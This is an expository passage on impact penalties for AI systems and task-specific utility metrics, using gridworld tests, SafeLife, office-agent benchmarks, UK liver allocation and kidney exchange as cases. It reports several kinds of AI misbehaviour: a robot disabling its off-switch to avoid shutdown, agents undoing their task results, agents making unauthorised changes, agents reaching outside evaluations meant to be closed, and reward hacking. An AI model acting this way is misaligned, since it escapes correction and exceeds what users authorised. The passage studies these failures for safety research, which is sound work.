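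Because R compares probabilities, it can ignore large effects that nobody could have predicted. In one example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who swings a very close election partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits. The breakfast still counts as low impact, for much the same reason that an expected-utility calculation can ignore symmetrical effects.

The weight, μ, is harder to set. Designers could start with μ so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the first setting at which it acts might already be dangerous. There may be no safe setting, because any action might have an impact simply by leading people to report and discuss it. One of their suggestions is to exempt the system's output message from the penalty. This lets the system do useful work, but the penalty then doesn't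 protect against a dangerous message.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured impact by what a system can still do afterwards. A state's reachability is 1 if the system is already in it, and shrinks by a fixed factor for each step needed to get there. With a factor of 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97. A state that the system can never reach scores 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

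*d* = average over all states *s* of max(R(baseline, *s*) – R(actual, *s*), 0)

An earlier kind of penalty depended only on whether the system could return to the baseline. Breaking one vase made that impossible, so breaking ninety-nine more added nothing to the penalty. Under relative reachability, the penalty rises with each broken vase, but not in proportion to the damage. Suppose that the only things in a room that can change are 100 vases, all intact in the baseline, and that the penalty doesn't depend on how many steps it takes to reach an arrangement. Breaking one vase puts half of all possible arrangements out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking all 100 raises it to almost 1, so the last ninety-nine vases together add about as much as the first.

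A measure based on goals can avoid this. If there are 100 goals, each to keep a different vase intact, breaking one vase makes 1 per cent of them impossible and breaking 50 makes half of them impossible.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation, a penalty based on goals. The designers pick some auxiliary goals, which the system does not pursue. They serve only to measure how much an action changes what the system could achieve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gave the formula in this form:

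score(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) – (λ / *n*) × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) – Qᵢ(*s*, nothing)|, summed over the *n* auxiliary goals

R(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for action *a* in state *s*, and λ is the weight. Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the system could expect to collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it started with action *a* in state *s*. The penalty is the average absolute change in Qᵢ across the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing.

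The method assumes that designers will find mistakes in the task reward and correct them later. A factory robot that has already broken the equipment can't do the corrected task well. Damaging actions tend to reduce a system's ability to achieve many different goals, so a system that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will often still be able to achieve the right one, even if nobody has written that goal down.

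In a hypothetical example, a robot carrying a box can go straight through a vase or take a slightly longer route around it. There are three auxiliary goals, and λ is 0.5.

| | Do nothing | Go straight | Go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ability to put flowers in the vase | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ability to keep the floor dry | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ability to reach the charger | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
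| Average absolute change | 0 | 0.467 | 0.067 |
| Score | 0 | 0.767 | 0.867 |

The robot goes around, although going straight would earn more task reward. Going straight would also bring the robot closer to its charger, which would add to the penalty even though it is an improvement, because the formula counts changes in either direction.

With λ below 0.25, the robot would go straight through the vase. With λ above 13.5, it would stand still, because even the careful route would score less than zero. The range in which it goes round the vase is wide because that route gives 13.5 units of reward per unit of change, compared with about 2.1 for going straight. If going round changed the three abilities by an average of 0.45, it would give only 2.0, and the robot would not choose it at any value of λ. Armstrong and Levinstein feared this kind of case on a larger scale, in which the system either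 does nothing or does harm.

### Gridworlds and the choice of baseline

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of a few dozen squares. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a robot scored 1 for behaving as its designers wanted and 0 for causing the harm that the test was meant to detect. Each reported score is an average over 20 runs. In one test, a box blocked the shortest route, and a robot taking that route pushed the box into a corner, where it could not get it out. A robot with no penalty did this and scored 0. Robots penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1.

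The same experiments showed that a badly chosen baseline can make a penalty harmful. In one, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the robot heads for a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer's meal counts as an irreversible change, so the robot takes the dish off the belt. Robots with either penalty scored 0, while a robot without one scored 0.8. Comparing the actual state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing fixes this, since the customer would have eaten then too. With that baseline, the scores were close to 1.

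But the do-nothing baseline can reward a robot for undoing a good result. In another test, a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end, and the robot earns its reward by lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so every moment it stays intact counts as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. By the same logic, when an ambulance saves a patient, the patient's survival is a lasting deviation from the world in which the ambulance stayed at its base.

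Turner and colleagues fixed this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing would also leave it intact, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. They tested the complete method on five gridworlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and a robot that looked nine steps ahead, and it passed all five. Relative reachability with the do-nothing baseline passed three, and a robot with no penalty passed two. Versions that lacked one of the method's features passed three or four.

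One of the five shows why the penalty counts gains as well as losses. The robot is about to shut down, but it can prevent this by disabling its off-switch. Staying on makes it better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone does nothing to discourage it from disabling the switch.

These results are proofs of concept. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty in each test and kept the one that produced the best behaviour, as judged by a score the robot never received. Designers of a real robot have no such score for unforeseen side effects, and if they had one, they could train the robot on it directly.

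### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

For some systems, doing nothing is dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car on a motorway, which would crash if it stopped acting. In these cases, using inaction as the baseline for measuring side effects also hides smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a car on a winding road would not be penalized for spilling coffee, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash caused by inaction.

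The proposed fix is to compare the system with a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road. Someone has to design that policy for each task, and Lindner and colleagues consider this an open problem for systems that need continuous control. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related baseline from a blog post by Kosoy, namely the expected performance of an agent that always leaves the decision to a human. An ambulance service could compare its program with the dispatchers' existing practice instead of with an ambulance that never leaves.

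The stepwise baseline has its own drawback, because undoing an action is sometimes useful. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot should undo steps it took to complete the task, such as opening the door, but not the result of the task. Lindner and colleagues conclude that existing baselines either permit both kinds of undoing or remove the incentive for both.

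Krakovna and others later proposed keeping the do-nothing baseline and rewarding the system in every state where its task is complete, so that it loses reward if it undoes the result. Lindner and colleagues object that the extra reward may be large enough to outweigh real side effects in those states, that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that a system that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has an incentive to prevent people from switching it off.

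### Delayed effects

A penalty that compares acting with doing nothing for a single step can miss most of an effect that takes longer. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step that the robot stays on, and each later step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the off-switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step, with the option to disable the switch at the next, is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though a robot that kept doing nothing would be shut down and lose everything.

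To fix this, the program can simulate doing nothing for several further steps after each choice and compare the abilities that remain. By then only the robot that disabled the switch is still running, and the penalty rises to about 250. Turner and colleagues make the comparison at a single later step, so the penalty doesn't count effects that appear after that step. Krakovna and colleagues make it at every later step, giving less weight to more distant ones.

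Both methods need a reliable simulator, and the planning robots in these experiments had a perfect one. Simulating ahead also makes the problem of the open door worse. As soon as the robot opens the door, the simulation shows that the vase will break, so the robot receives the full penalty whether or not it then closes the door.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) describes a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live square dies unless two or three are. The agent adds or removes live squares to build patterns in marked areas or clear away red patterns. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs these green patterns, compared with how the grid would have developed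 without it.

A simple penalty for each square that differed from its starting state worked poorly. When the penalty was weighted heavily, the agents tended to do nothing. In grids with "spawners", which create new live squares at random, agents destroyed the spawners to stop the grid from changing.

Turner and colleagues then tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using one auxiliary goal that a neural network generated from random exploration. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

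| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns, easy | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green squares | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

The result with spawners is the most impressive, because the simple penalty usually earned no reward there. On two of the static tasks, the simple penalty prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation did, but it earned less reward. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in their training environments, so these figures are weak evidence of how the agents would perform in unfamiliar ones. When the researchers raised the weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

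### Tests on language-model agents

Many newer systems are language models that use software tools such as email and calendars. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most research on their side effects has been about how to evaluate them. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless request but also causes damage, such as deleting unrelated files. These cases count as passes in an ordinary success rate.

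*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured something close to this with 201 office tasks and 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared this list with the changes the model made. The models completed 89.2 per cent of the tasks and made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

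Among successful runs, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. This figure includes 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding an email when two messages match the description. The model should ask which one the user means, but these tasks have no required result, so every run counts as successful. In the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The study measures whether the user permitted a change, not how much harm it caused.

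Its most useful finding for narrow domains is that models made unauthorised changes less often when the item they had to change stood largely alone. They did so in 9.4 per cent of those runs, compared with 22.1 per cent when the item belonged to a series or thread and 21.0 per cent when related records existed in other tools. The tasks also differed in other ways, so these connections may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results are consistent with side effects being easier to avoid in a domain with few connections.

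Penalties can also reduce the side effects of language models' actions. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents granted each other favours, some of which could harm an absent team. An explicit penalty reduced the share of these risky favours that caused harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent. It also reduced the share of requests granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so part of the reduction in harm came from agents doing less. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier changes seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant favours.

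*HarvestBench* (2026) tests what agents will give up to avoid a harm that their instructions never mention. The agents have to use fuel to avoid killing animals. In the older methods, the weight λ sets a similar trade-off. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting λ during use. They raise it after a violation and lower it otherwise, until violations settle at a chosen rate.

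### Small impacts that add up

A penalty on one system's side effects does not limit the combined effects of many systems. Suppose a hundred ambulance services each run a program that sends one extra patient a day to the same specialist burns unit. Each program has only a small effect, but the unit receives a hundred more patients a day.

To fix this, Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each system indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. They call this a patch and do not claim that it solves every such problem. Another of their examples shows its limits. Two AIs each calculate one coordinate for a laser that could deflect an asteroid, and each assumes that the other is switched off. Under that assumption, each has a low impact because one coordinate is useless without the other, but together they deflect the asteroid. The large effect is intended here, but the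 same arrangement could produce a harmful one.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions giving a system a limited budget of impact. An operator could set one for a whole policy over a year, or for all the services that use the same hospital. Someone then has to monitor the total, because no single program can observe it.

### Which changes matter

Every action changes something, so a penalty also needs a way to tell important changes from trivial ones. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment even ordinary movement leads to a very different future. The penalty then stops the system from acting if its weight is high and lets real harms through if its weight is low. Better prediction makes this worse, because a system that foresees more consequences of each movement is penalized for more of them. Coarse descriptions like Armstrong and Levinstein's reduce the problem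 but don't solve it, since coarse facts include the weather. The penalty would still have to distinguish a slight change in tomorrow's weather, which matters little to people, from a hurricane, which matters a great deal.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, and learning the weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary goals that are relevant to the setting, such as handling vases and keeping the floor clean. Both suggestions are sensible, but they bring back some of the work of specifying values that a general penalty was meant to avoid.

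The measures are also based on what the system can do, which may differ from what happens to people. For example, the pain of the patient left waiting at B does not affect the ambulance program's ability to achieve most goals, so attainable utility preservation would miss it unless somebody included a goal about pain. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes the related criticism that research on side effects has typically looked at passive things such as broken objects, although an assistant that helps one person can also reduce a bystander's ability to act. Its proposed measure tracks losses in that ability. It would cover somebody whom the assistant shuts out of a room, but it would cover a patient's pain only to the extent that the pain limits what he can do.

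### Checking that a deployment is closed

All these penalties depend on a description of the world, and the penalty for changing anything the description leaves out is zero. A good score in SafeLife therefore shows only that an agent disturbs little in SafeLife, where the grid is the whole world. Whether a real domain is similarly limited depends on the deployment, including the system's network connections, its accounts and the people who act on its output.

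AI agents have reached outside systems even during evaluations that their operators intended to be closed. The AI developer Anthropic reported this about its own agents in July 2026, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a case involving another developer's agents in August.

The ambulance program's specification lists only three options, and the service would have to check that the installed software can do nothing else. If it can also write to hospital records or send messages to crews, it has more options than its designers analysed. The service could restrict those permissions, then compare the software's log with a list of authorised changes, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does for office tasks. The log would not show how callers or dispatchers respond to the program, so the service would have to study those effects separately. It would also need to check the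 software's options again whenever somebody connected it to another system.

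## Utility metrics made for one task: the case of medicine

Anyone who penalises a system for changing its surroundings has to specify which changes matter. Designers of a utility metric must likewise specify which outcomes matter, but they can do this for a single task without first resolving general questions of moral philosophy. Health services have used such metrics for decades, and since 2018 the United Kingdom has used one for many donated livers to decide which patient is offered the organ first.

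### The free variables of consequentialism

A programmer who wants to build a consequentialist machine must first choose a version of the theory. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) calls the points on which the versions differ "free variables". The general theory leaves these variables open, and people's intuitions about their right values conflict.

The designers of a narrow domain have already decided whose good counts and over what period. They still have to decide what counts as good, which might be pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of several things. They also have to decide how to combine the results, such as by taking the total, taking the average or giving extra weight to the worst off. Two programmers could both call themselves utilitarians, make different choices and write programs that disagree about most hard cases.

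Shulman and his co-authors also argue that a person who believes in maximising total pleasure still has ordinary sympathies and will probably hesitate when the theory requires something monstrous, whereas a program that contains only the theory has nothing to make it hesitate. They conclude that machine ethics has to draw on moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements.

The designers of a task metric choose its settings, such as which outcome to count and when, by agreement. A hospital can agree to count the patients who are alive thirty days after surgery without deciding whether pleasure is the only good. This agreement makes it possible to build the program, but it is not evidence that the hospital chose the right settings.

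### Lives or life-years

The basic version of the invented ambulance example, leaving later calls aside, has so far counted lives. Suppose the patient at A is 80 and would live another 5 years after surviving this emergency, while the patient at B is 30 and would live another 50. If the service counts life-years instead, the scores are

A: 0.20 × 5 = 1.0

B: 0.15 × 50 = 7.5

The ambulance now goes to B, although none of the predicted risks has changed. The program now requires each patient's remaining years of life, which the old metric did not use.

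Counting lives and counting life-years are two cases of a formula that values saving someone with *y* years left at *y*ᵏ. If *k* is 0, everybody counts as 1, and if *k* is 1, the program counts life-years. B scores higher when 0.15 × 50ᵏ is greater than 0.20 × 5ᵏ, which is true when *k* is above about 0.125. Even a slight preference for longer remaining lives therefore reverses the choice. The service could not work out which *k* to use from any record of past calls. Someone who thinks everybody has an equal claim to rescue will choose 0, and someone who thinks it is worse to die at 30 than at 80 will choose a higher number.

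### Quality-adjusted life-years

A plain life-year counts the same whether the patient spends it in good health or in constant pain. The quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, corrects for this. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes it as a metric used by the UK's National Health Service that gives a set value to each expected life-year, weighted by the quality of that life. The weight is normally 1 for full health and 0 for death, so

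QALYs = Σ (years in a state of health × quality weight of that state)

Suppose a patient would live 4 years at a quality of 0.5 without treatment, or 10 years at 0.9 with it. That is 2 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) without treatment and 9 with it, so successful treatment gains 7 QALYs. If the treatment works three times in four and otherwise makes no difference, the expected gain is 5.25 QALYs.

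Researchers get the quality weights by asking people. A common question is how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. If the answer is five, the weight is 0.5. The weight measures a preference, and it can differ depending on whether the researchers ask patients with the condition or members of the public imagining it.

QALYs are useful because they let a health service compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug, but they build in some uncomfortable value judgements. Keeping someone alive for ten years gains 10 QALYs if that person is in full health and 7 if a permanent disability lowers the weight to 0.7, so a strict maximiser would rescue the healthier person first. The total is also the same whether one person gains ten QALYs or ten people gain one each. Eckersley adds that impossibility theorems from population ethics apply to the QALY and to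 any AI system that implements it.

### How the UK offers livers

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK, had 781 patients on its liver transplant list at the end of March 2025, according to its annual liver report. Doctors once had much more say in who received a liver. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes the older system, in which a transplant centre received an offer based on the donor's location and then chose one of its own patients, unless a patient in an urgent category had priority.

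The new scheme began with a working group in November 2013. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. Counting survival from that day includes patients who die before they get a transplant. If a scheme were judged by survival after the operation, it would look good if it gave livers to the healthiest candidates and let the others die waiting.

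The candidates were allocation by need, by utility and by benefit. The invented figures below show how they differ.

| Patient | Expected years without a transplant | Expected years with one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Y | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Z | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

A rule based on need gives the liver to patient X, who will die soonest without it. A rule based on utility, as transplant doctors use the term, gives it to Z, who will live longest with it. A rule based on benefit gives it to Y, who gains the most from it. All three rules score outcomes using the same predictions. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in a simulation comparing the three rules with the existing system, the benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised the patients' total life-years. The working group recommended the benefit model in November 2014.

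The Transplant Benefit Score puts the idea into a formula:

score = predicted survival with this liver – predicted survival without a transplant, both counted over five years

*Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the prediction uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Because it uses donor facts, each patient gets a new score for every liver. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that the person with the highest score on the whole UK list is offered the liver.

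The score is used to allocate only some livers. A liver from an adult who has died by brain-stem criteria is offered first to "super-urgent" patients, then to other priority groups in order, including people who need a liver together with a heart, lungs or intestine. It reaches the ordinary adult list only after that. The score is not used for livers from donors who died when their circulation stopped, and the local centre picks the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers March 2018 to September 2025, reports that 1,699 of 6,623 transplants were of this kind.

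An offer doesn't always lead to a transplant, because the surgeon can turn it down. One patient received 34 offers during the period. But a centre that accepts an offer for a named patient may not give the liver to anybody else, so the ranking still limits who can receive it.

### What the five-year limit leaves out

This score counts at most five years of benefit from a transplant, however long the transplant would keep the patient alive. Seven patient organisations objected to the limit in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response to an official review of the scheme. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors typically diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. The organisations say the scheme's designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data, and that the limit underestimates the benefit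 to younger patients.

A simplified calculation shows how. If a patient's death rate is a constant *r* per year, the expected time alive within the first *T* years is

(1 – e⁻ʳᵀ) / *r*

In an invented example, one patient is 62, with a death rate of 0.50 a year without a transplant and 0.06 with one. The other is 30, with rates of 0.30 and 0.025.

| Years counted | Gain for the patient aged 62 | Gain for the patient aged 30 |
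|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.48 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 5.53 | 5.68 |
| No limit | 14.7 | 36.7 |

The older patient ranks first over five years, but the order reverses at a little over nine years. Better surgery could not change the five-year ranking, because the younger patient's gain would rise only to 2.41 even if she were certain to survive all five years after the operation.

The limit removes nearly all of the younger patient's long-term advantage, so the ranking depends mostly on who is likely to die sooner while waiting. It doesn't favour older people directly. If these two patients had the same death rate without a transplant, the younger one would still score higher at five years. A cap has a similar effect in the ambulance example. With life-years capped at five, A scores 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 and B scores 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, so the ambulance goes back to A. B scores higher only when the cap is above six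 years and eight months.

Without the five-year limit, a 62-year-old would rank far below most 30-year-olds, and the scheme would need predictions for decades in which surgery and drugs will change. Five years is a defensible period for a forecast, but whether it is defensible for valuing a life is a separate question. The scheme used five years for both because of limits in its data.

The second half of the formula raises a less obvious problem. The score compares receiving this liver with never having a transplant, but a patient who misses one liver usually waits for another. About 70 per cent of patients who join the ordinary list for a liver alone receive one within two years. A patient near the top of the ranking may therefore lose little by missing one. But a patient whose age or diagnosis lowers her score is at a disadvantage each time a liver is offered, because the service applies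 the same ranking to every liver, and even a small difference in score can lead to a very long wait.

### Deaths and waiting times

The official case for the scheme is based on survival. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant, then simulated allocation for patients whose records they had not used to build the models. They also found that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the list fell, patients lived longer after joining it, and survival after the operation did not get worse. They conclude that the scheme met its objectives. The patient organisations also accept that fewer people have died waiting.

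The longer record is more mixed. According to the ninety-month review, 10 to 11 per cent of patients before the scheme died or became too ill to stay on the list within a year of joining. Afterwards the share ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the year. Within two years of joining, it was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme and 9 to 14 per cent after. Survival one year after a transplant did not differ significantly between the two periods.

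All of this evidence compares one period with another, and other things changed too. The pandemic interrupted named offers for more than three months in 2020, and surgeons have increasingly used machines that pump fluid through donated organs outside the body. The fall in deaths in the first two years is therefore reasonable evidence for the scheme, but much weaker evidence of how many lives the score itself saved.

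The designers never set out to equalise waiting time between groups of patients, and patient organisations say that some groups wait much longer than others. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, the official review agreed that this was true of people with primary sclerosing cholangitis and linked their disadvantage to the weight the scheme gives to age. One patient who had a transplant at 39 described waiting more than three years and being too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa. The organisations chose which accounts to present, so the accounts don't show how common long waits are, but they describe a harm that a survival score leaves out.

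The ninety-month review adds indirect evidence that the age mix of people who received livers from brain-dead donors differed significantly between years (*p* = 0.00066), although the median age of adults joining the ordinary list stayed between 54 and 56. The test does not show which age groups gained or why, and the transplant data include children, while the list median covers only adults.

Diagnosis also causes problems, which the scheme partly addresses with a crude remedy. Some patients need a liver because of debilitating symptoms, such as an itch so severe that they can't sleep, rather than because they are about to die. Suppose a patient would live ten years either way, at a quality of 0.4 without a transplant and 0.9 with one. The transplant gains her 5 QALYs but no life-years, so her benefit score would be zero. The scheme places certain conditions, including intractable itch,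 on a separate "variant syndrome" pathway, which receives a random tenth of the livers that reach the ordinary list. Over ninety months the pathway received 491 livers, 209 of which were transplanted into the pathway patients to whom the scheme had offered them.

The random tenth protects these patients from a metric that would rank them last. The fraction came from a judgement about how to share livers between groups, and it could not have been derived from a survival model.

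### The critics' evidence and the review

The strongest statistical criticism comes from a 2024 study, quoted by the patient organisations, in which Attia and colleagues modelled the effect of age on the ranking. They found that the algorithm predicts a larger benefit from transplantation as patients get older. An older patient who was not ill enough to qualify for the UK list could have a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe and urgent disease.

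That finding could reflect two separate faults: the five-year limit, which is a choice about what to value, and the survival models, which may have misjudged how quickly particular patients would die. Correcting one would not correct the other, so critics and officials could agree about every predicted death and still disagree about the ranking.

Officials have already had to correct the models. The first version dated from 2014, and NHS Blood and Transplant updated its estimates only in October 2022. In March 2023, Attia and others published a letter in *The Lancet* about "implausible" output from the algorithm. That May, after discussion with its monitoring committee, the organisation set one factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero in the models for patients without cancer. The factor had been statistically significant, but a variable that improves a model's fit to past records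 can still be a poor reason to move a person up or down a list.

The committee had also worried that too few offers were reaching patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. NHS Blood and Transplant adjusted the algorithm to correct what the patient organisations call an unintended consequence. In April 2025, the organisations were still asking whether the change had worked.

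According to PSC Support's September statement, a draft of the official review's report went further than these repairs. It recommended that the revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, and that it include a score based on need, with measures of quality of life and more clinical information. It also recommended an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's priority. The reviewers acknowledged that nobody yet has a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

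Allocating livers by need instead of benefit would change the moral aim. With the invented patients X, Y and Z, the liver would go to X instead of Y under a pure need score, and half a year of expected survival would be lost. Adding quality of life changes what counts as good. Neither change depends on the old survival predictions being wrong, although some may have been.

Derek Manas, NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director for transplantation, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2024 study with Attia. The organisation's statisticians were still helping to evaluate and carry out the changes in late 2025. PSC Support has a reason to press for speed, since it says officials had left some agreed adjustments undone for more than five years.

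### Weights from the public in kidney exchange

Moral weights play a more limited role in kidney exchange. A person who needs a kidney may have a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. If a second patient and donor have the same problem, and each donor is compatible with the other patient, the two pairs can swap kidneys. With many pairs, a computer searches for a set of swaps, called a matching, that produces as many transplants as possible.

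Often several matchings give the same number of transplants. Suppose pair 2 can swap with either pair 1 or pair 3, and no other swap is possible. Either swap gives two transplants, so the program can't choose between patient 1 and patient 3 by counting transplants. Without a further rule, the choice may depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the records.

Freedman and others addressed such ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They derived weights for different kinds of patient from judgements made by members of the public, and used the weights to choose among matchings of the same size. Shulman and colleagues had asked for something similar, a machine whose settings come from evidence about people's moral judgements.

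One standard way to turn choices between pairs of patients into weights assumes that

probability of choosing *i* over *j* = *w*ᵢ / (*w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ)

where *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are the weights. If 80 per cent of people would give the kidney to a patient of type *i*, that type has four times the weight of type *j*. The program then adds up the weights of the patients in each of the largest matchings and takes the highest total. Because it compares only matchings of equal size, the weights can never reduce the number of transplants. A program that maximised total weight from the start could choose one heavily weighted patient over three patients with low weights.

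This order of steps confines the moral weighting to a small part of the decision and makes it easy to find. Anyone can read the table of weights and object to it. In the liver scheme, by contrast, age affects the ranking through survival models and a time limit, so it took a modelling study to show how much age mattered.

However, the kidney method also has built-in choices. The goal of "as many transplants as possible" treats every transplant as equal and may disadvantage patients who are hard to match. The researchers choose which characteristics to ask about. Averaging the answers also hides disagreement. If 60 per cent of people would always favour patient 1 and 40 per cent would always favour patient 3, patient 1 gets a weight 1.5 times as large and wins every tie, so the minority's view never affects an outcome. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) uses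 data from the same research group at Duke University to study such differences between people.

Survey respondents can be prejudiced, and weights based on their answers can reflect that prejudice. If a health service would not let doctors rank patients by some characteristic, it needs to explain why it may rank them that way itself when a majority approves. It can leave the characteristic out of the weights, but it would then be overruling the public's judgement with its own.

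### What a metric lets people check

A shared score makes patients comparable across the country. Before 2018, a patient's chance of getting a liver from a brain-dead donor depended partly on which centre had listed her and which other patients it was treating. Now the same formula ranks everyone on the ordinary list, and two hospitals that disagree about a case can at least identify which figure is in dispute.

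Written rules also make audits possible. In September 2019, new schemes for kidneys and pancreases introduced an unexpected and untested change to the liver program, which altered the number of patients in its rankings. NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change after eight days. Auditors could call the change an error only because the scheme specified what the ranking should have been. They can check the variant-syndrome draw in the same way, and 491 of 4,910 livers is exactly the tenth that the rules require.

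Patients have had much less access than auditors. In 2025 the seven organisations were still asking for peer review of the calculation and a clear account of how much each variable counted. A formula with 28 inputs may be opaque to a patient who wants to know why she keeps missing out, even if it is explicit to the statisticians who maintain it. She also can't make much use of an appeals process until she can see her own score.

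The service can also check the metric's predictions against its records, although predictions for untreated patients are harder to test, as with the ambulance program. But a doctor's unrecorded sense that one patient is the better candidate is even harder to test.

None of these checks tests whether the settings are right. The liver scheme could predict every death correctly and still value only time alive, stop counting at five years and leave waiting time out of its aims. It also sorts patients into two groups, largely by their entitlement to NHS care, and considers the second group for a liver only after every centre has declined it for the first. This rule settles whose good counts before the program calculates any score. Better data can make the score more accurate, but the people who run the scheme have to defend those choices on moral grounds.

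## What happens when an incomplete metric is optimised

An incomplete metric does little harm when people use it only to describe results, but it is more dangerous when a program searches for ways to raise it.

Most task metrics are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people value. An ambulance service might score its dispatch program by the share of calls that a crew reaches within a target time, because it knows arrival times immediately but survival only later. Fast arrivals usually save lives, but a program that maximised this share would send a crew to a patient with a sprained ankle whom it could reach just within the target time, rather than to a dying patient whom it would reach just after it.

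### Why harder optimisation can widen the gap

The option with the highest proxy score tends to be one whose score is too high. Suppose each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, half of the winning option's score is true value and half is error. With ten options, the winner scores 2.18 on average, of which 1.09 is true value. With 1,000 options, it scores 4.58, of which 2.29 is true value. The average error in the winner's score is more than twice as large with 1,000 options, but the winner is still a better option on average.

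Optimising an incomplete metric does harm only when the metric's errors favour the wrong behaviour. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest harmless case, a proxy that overrates every option by the same amount and so still ranks them perfectly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, average true value changes direction at most once as optimisation of the proxy gets stronger. Designers worry most about the case in which true value rises until optimisation reaches a "hacking threshold" and then falls.

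Tests on a weak system may not reveal that threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. It predicts that the four forms will appear roughly in order as optimisation gets stronger, from ordinary selection error to deliberate manipulation of the proxy.

### The incomplete-metric theorem

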